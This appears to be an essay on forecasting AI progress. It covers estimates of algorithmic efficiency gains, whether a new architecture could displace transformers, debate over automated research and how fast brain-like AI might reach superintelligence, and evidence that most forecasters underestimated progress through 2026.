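METR's trend begins with GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. As far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, the later models are also transformers, so the trend covers several changes in training but no change of architecture. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' trend in training efficiency uses data from 2012 to 2023, covering models from recurrent networks to ones like GPT-4. It includes the transformer's displacement of the LSTM, so a similar change in future wouldn't necessarily break the trend.

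In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out how much of this algorithmic progress came from transformers displacing LSTMs. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers without most of the improvements made since 2017. For each pair of designs, they measured how many times as much compute the worse one needed to match the better one. They then extrapolated the results to the compute used to train leading models in 2023.

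| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | |

The shares use logarithms, because the gains multiply.

A forecaster who extends the long trend is therefore assuming more displacements. A gain of 3,360-fold over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year, or 40-fold over five years. Without the switch to transformers, the gain would have been just under 10-fold. Even if all of that came in the six years after 2017, it would be about 1.5-fold a year, or between 6- and 7-fold over five years. Another new architecture would be consistent with the long trend, which might break without one.

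The smoothness of the trend is misleading as well. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM in these experiments needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grows with the scale of training, roughly as

advantage = constant × compute^p.

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the advantage grows by a factor of 4.1^p each year. A p of about 0.35 gives 63% a year, the rate they report for recent transformers measured against an LSTM. The same models have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so by that measure their yearly progress is zero. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from the 2017 transformer, whose advantage grew as developers bought more chips.

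Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future, which seems right given how small the experiments were. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the results to several orders of magnitude more compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning might have helped the LSTM. Poor tuning of older designs also exaggerated newer designs' leads in image recognition. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two designs' scaling rates by 25% in either direction, the switch to transformers and the better balance of model size and data still accounted for most of the total.

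### Progress without a new architecture

These experiments left out two large sources of progress, better data and training after the first stage. MIT CSAIL reported that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate also doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which developers can train models for specifically.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a rough idea of how the parts fit together. In early 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Seven years later, an open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might break down as

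6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better designs and training algorithms) × 2.5 (more efficient code) × 8 (better data) = 600.

These are guesses, but both models are transformers, so the whole saving came without a displacement.

Recent estimates that include these sources are much higher than the old trend. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts overall progress at around 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The post notes that this rate seems odd, because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs aren't very different. It suggests that much of the difference comes from data.

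Some of that progress comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Distillation makes it much cheaper to reach a level that another model has already reached, but it can't push the best models forward. MIRI's figure is for this kind of catching up, so it would be a mistake to expect the strongest models to improve at the same rate.

Still, trend forecasts are more plausible than they would seem from the figures on architecture alone. The transformer's design has improved slowly, but developers can make progress without replacing it as long as they keep finding better data and training methods.

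The same evidence complicates forecasts of self-improvement. The usual model of automated research assumes that

efficiency = constant × (total research effort so far)^r.

If AI does the research and efficiency gains add more AI researchers, progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1 and gradually slows when it is below 1. Each doubling of total effort takes about 13% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 15% more if r is 0.8. Epoch AI reports estimates both above and below 1.

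Those estimates credit researchers with gains that may have come from using more compute. If so, r is lower than it seems, and automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would need to find something as important as the transformer, or much better data. The Epoch post leans against a runaway acceleration but treats the question as wide open, and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in one year. A forecast that AI will find its own successor therefore depends more on a new architecture than a forecast that extends the trend does.

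### Would forecasters see a new approach coming?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in 2021 that people would usually notice a new approach to AI before it overtook the incumbent. If AI is very valuable, many people will try many ways of building it. A slightly worse version of any invention is usually easier to make, so somebody makes that first. A new approach therefore tends to start out worse than the incumbent and needs a lot of work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it wins, but in a large one people usually invest heavily well before then. Forecasters can then compare the continuous progress curves of the two approaches and estimate when they will cross.

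Christiano gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples, and expected the same pattern if something replaces deep learning. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but unlikely within five.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, with exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Byrnes's main reply is that people would get little warning. Brain-like AI would also work badly before it worked well, but hardly anyone would notice while language models could do everything it could do. By the time it did something impressive that language models couldn't, researchers might need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. Byrnes expects this last stage to take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all. In the crossing-time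 formula, this corresponds to a rival that improves enormously faster than the incumbent.

Byrnes also asks what would slow such a rival down. Brain-like AI might need only a single gaming chip to train, and neuroscientists have already described the brain in great detail. Gradual progress would require a problem that takes years to fix but doesn't stop early versions from looking impressive.

Greenblatt replied in a comment on *Foom and Doom 1* that early versions of the new approach might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing this gap would take time. He also argued that researchers would combine the new approach with language models, or train it on human text, because that would give useful results sooner. The gains from the new approach would therefore partly blend into the existing trend.

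Both sides use AlphaZero, which learned without human games, as a test case. Byrnes points out that once such a program reaches the level of a skilled human, which takes a lot of work, getting far beyond that level takes very little more. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to far beyond the best human at Go took 30 to 300 times as much compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, that increase would take between two and a half and four years. Greenblatt acknowledges, though, that a company with large data centres already running could make much of the increase at once.

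Byrnes objected to mixing in human text, arguing that pure imitation would get in the way. He said a person who automatically repeated what others said, instead of asking what they meant, would understand less. Greenblatt countered that language models plainly learn general skills from text, and that researchers only need to find some way to use that text.

Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, the brain must consist of many parts that were useful one at a time, so a partial copy should be useful too. Someone else replied that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of simpler working machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

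In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes returned to the dispute and estimated that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, despite enormous research effort. This suggests that once people start using a new approach, they soon get close to the best it can do. Byrnes rightly calls the evidence weak. Nobody found the better balance between model size and data until 2022, even though it improved training efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 scale.

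The history of AI gives some support to both sides. Alternatives to attention followed Christiano's pattern closely. They began in small models, spent years behind the transformer, and then entered large models as parts of hybrids, as Greenblatt would expect. By contrast, AlphaZero was already ahead of Stockfish when outsiders first learned that it could play chess. Christiano had allowed for this possibility, since a large private project can make gradual progress that looks sudden to everyone else.

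Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another way to miss the warning. Suppose a rival needs twice as much compute as the transformer at today's largest scale, but its relative efficiency rises with scale as the transformer's did against the LSTM, with p = 0.35. The rival would match the transformer once compute had grown about sevenfold, which takes 1.4 years at 4.1-fold a year. In a university experiment at a thousandth of today's largest scale, the same rival would need about 22 times as much compute as the transformer and would look uncompetitive. Its relative efficiency would rise smoothly up to the crossing, but only a few companies could afford to measure it at scales close to that point.

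Some warning therefore seems more likely than none, but the public may see little of it. Forecasters who rely on published results should look for designs whose disadvantage shrinks as researchers make them larger, even if those designs still perform worse in every comparison.

### Forecasters have mostly been too slow

The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record on general forecasting questions) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

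Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the total was already $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most about progress, predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, and models had reached 94% by September.

Neither revenue nor a mathematics score depends on how a system works. A forecaster might have predicted the FrontierMath score correctly for the wrong reason, because they were sure that a new approach that was very good at mathematics would replace language models in 2026. So Todd's scoring directly supports only the claim that progress was faster than people expected.

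We do know, however, that the systems that produced these results were large neural networks trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning, so over this period deep learning was extended rather than displaced. We can't tell from the results whether those systems still used transformers, because their designs remain secret.

How much these results should change a forecast depends on when the forecaster expected current methods to stall. Suppose someone who expected a stall by 2026 would have given results this strong a 10% chance, and someone who expected no stall would have given them 50%. The results then favour the second view over the first by five to one. Someone who expected a stall in 2035 would also have given them 50%, so the results don't count against that view. When Todd did the scoring, Byrnes's range had not begun and LeCun's deadline was still more than a year away.

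Displacement could also come sooner, even though language models beat expectations. If AI speeds up research on the incumbent and the rival equally, so that both improve twice as fast, the difference between their rates doubles and the rival overtakes the incumbent in half the time. But language models might help their own developers more, because those developers have far more code and data for them to work with, and the rival would then take longer to catch up.
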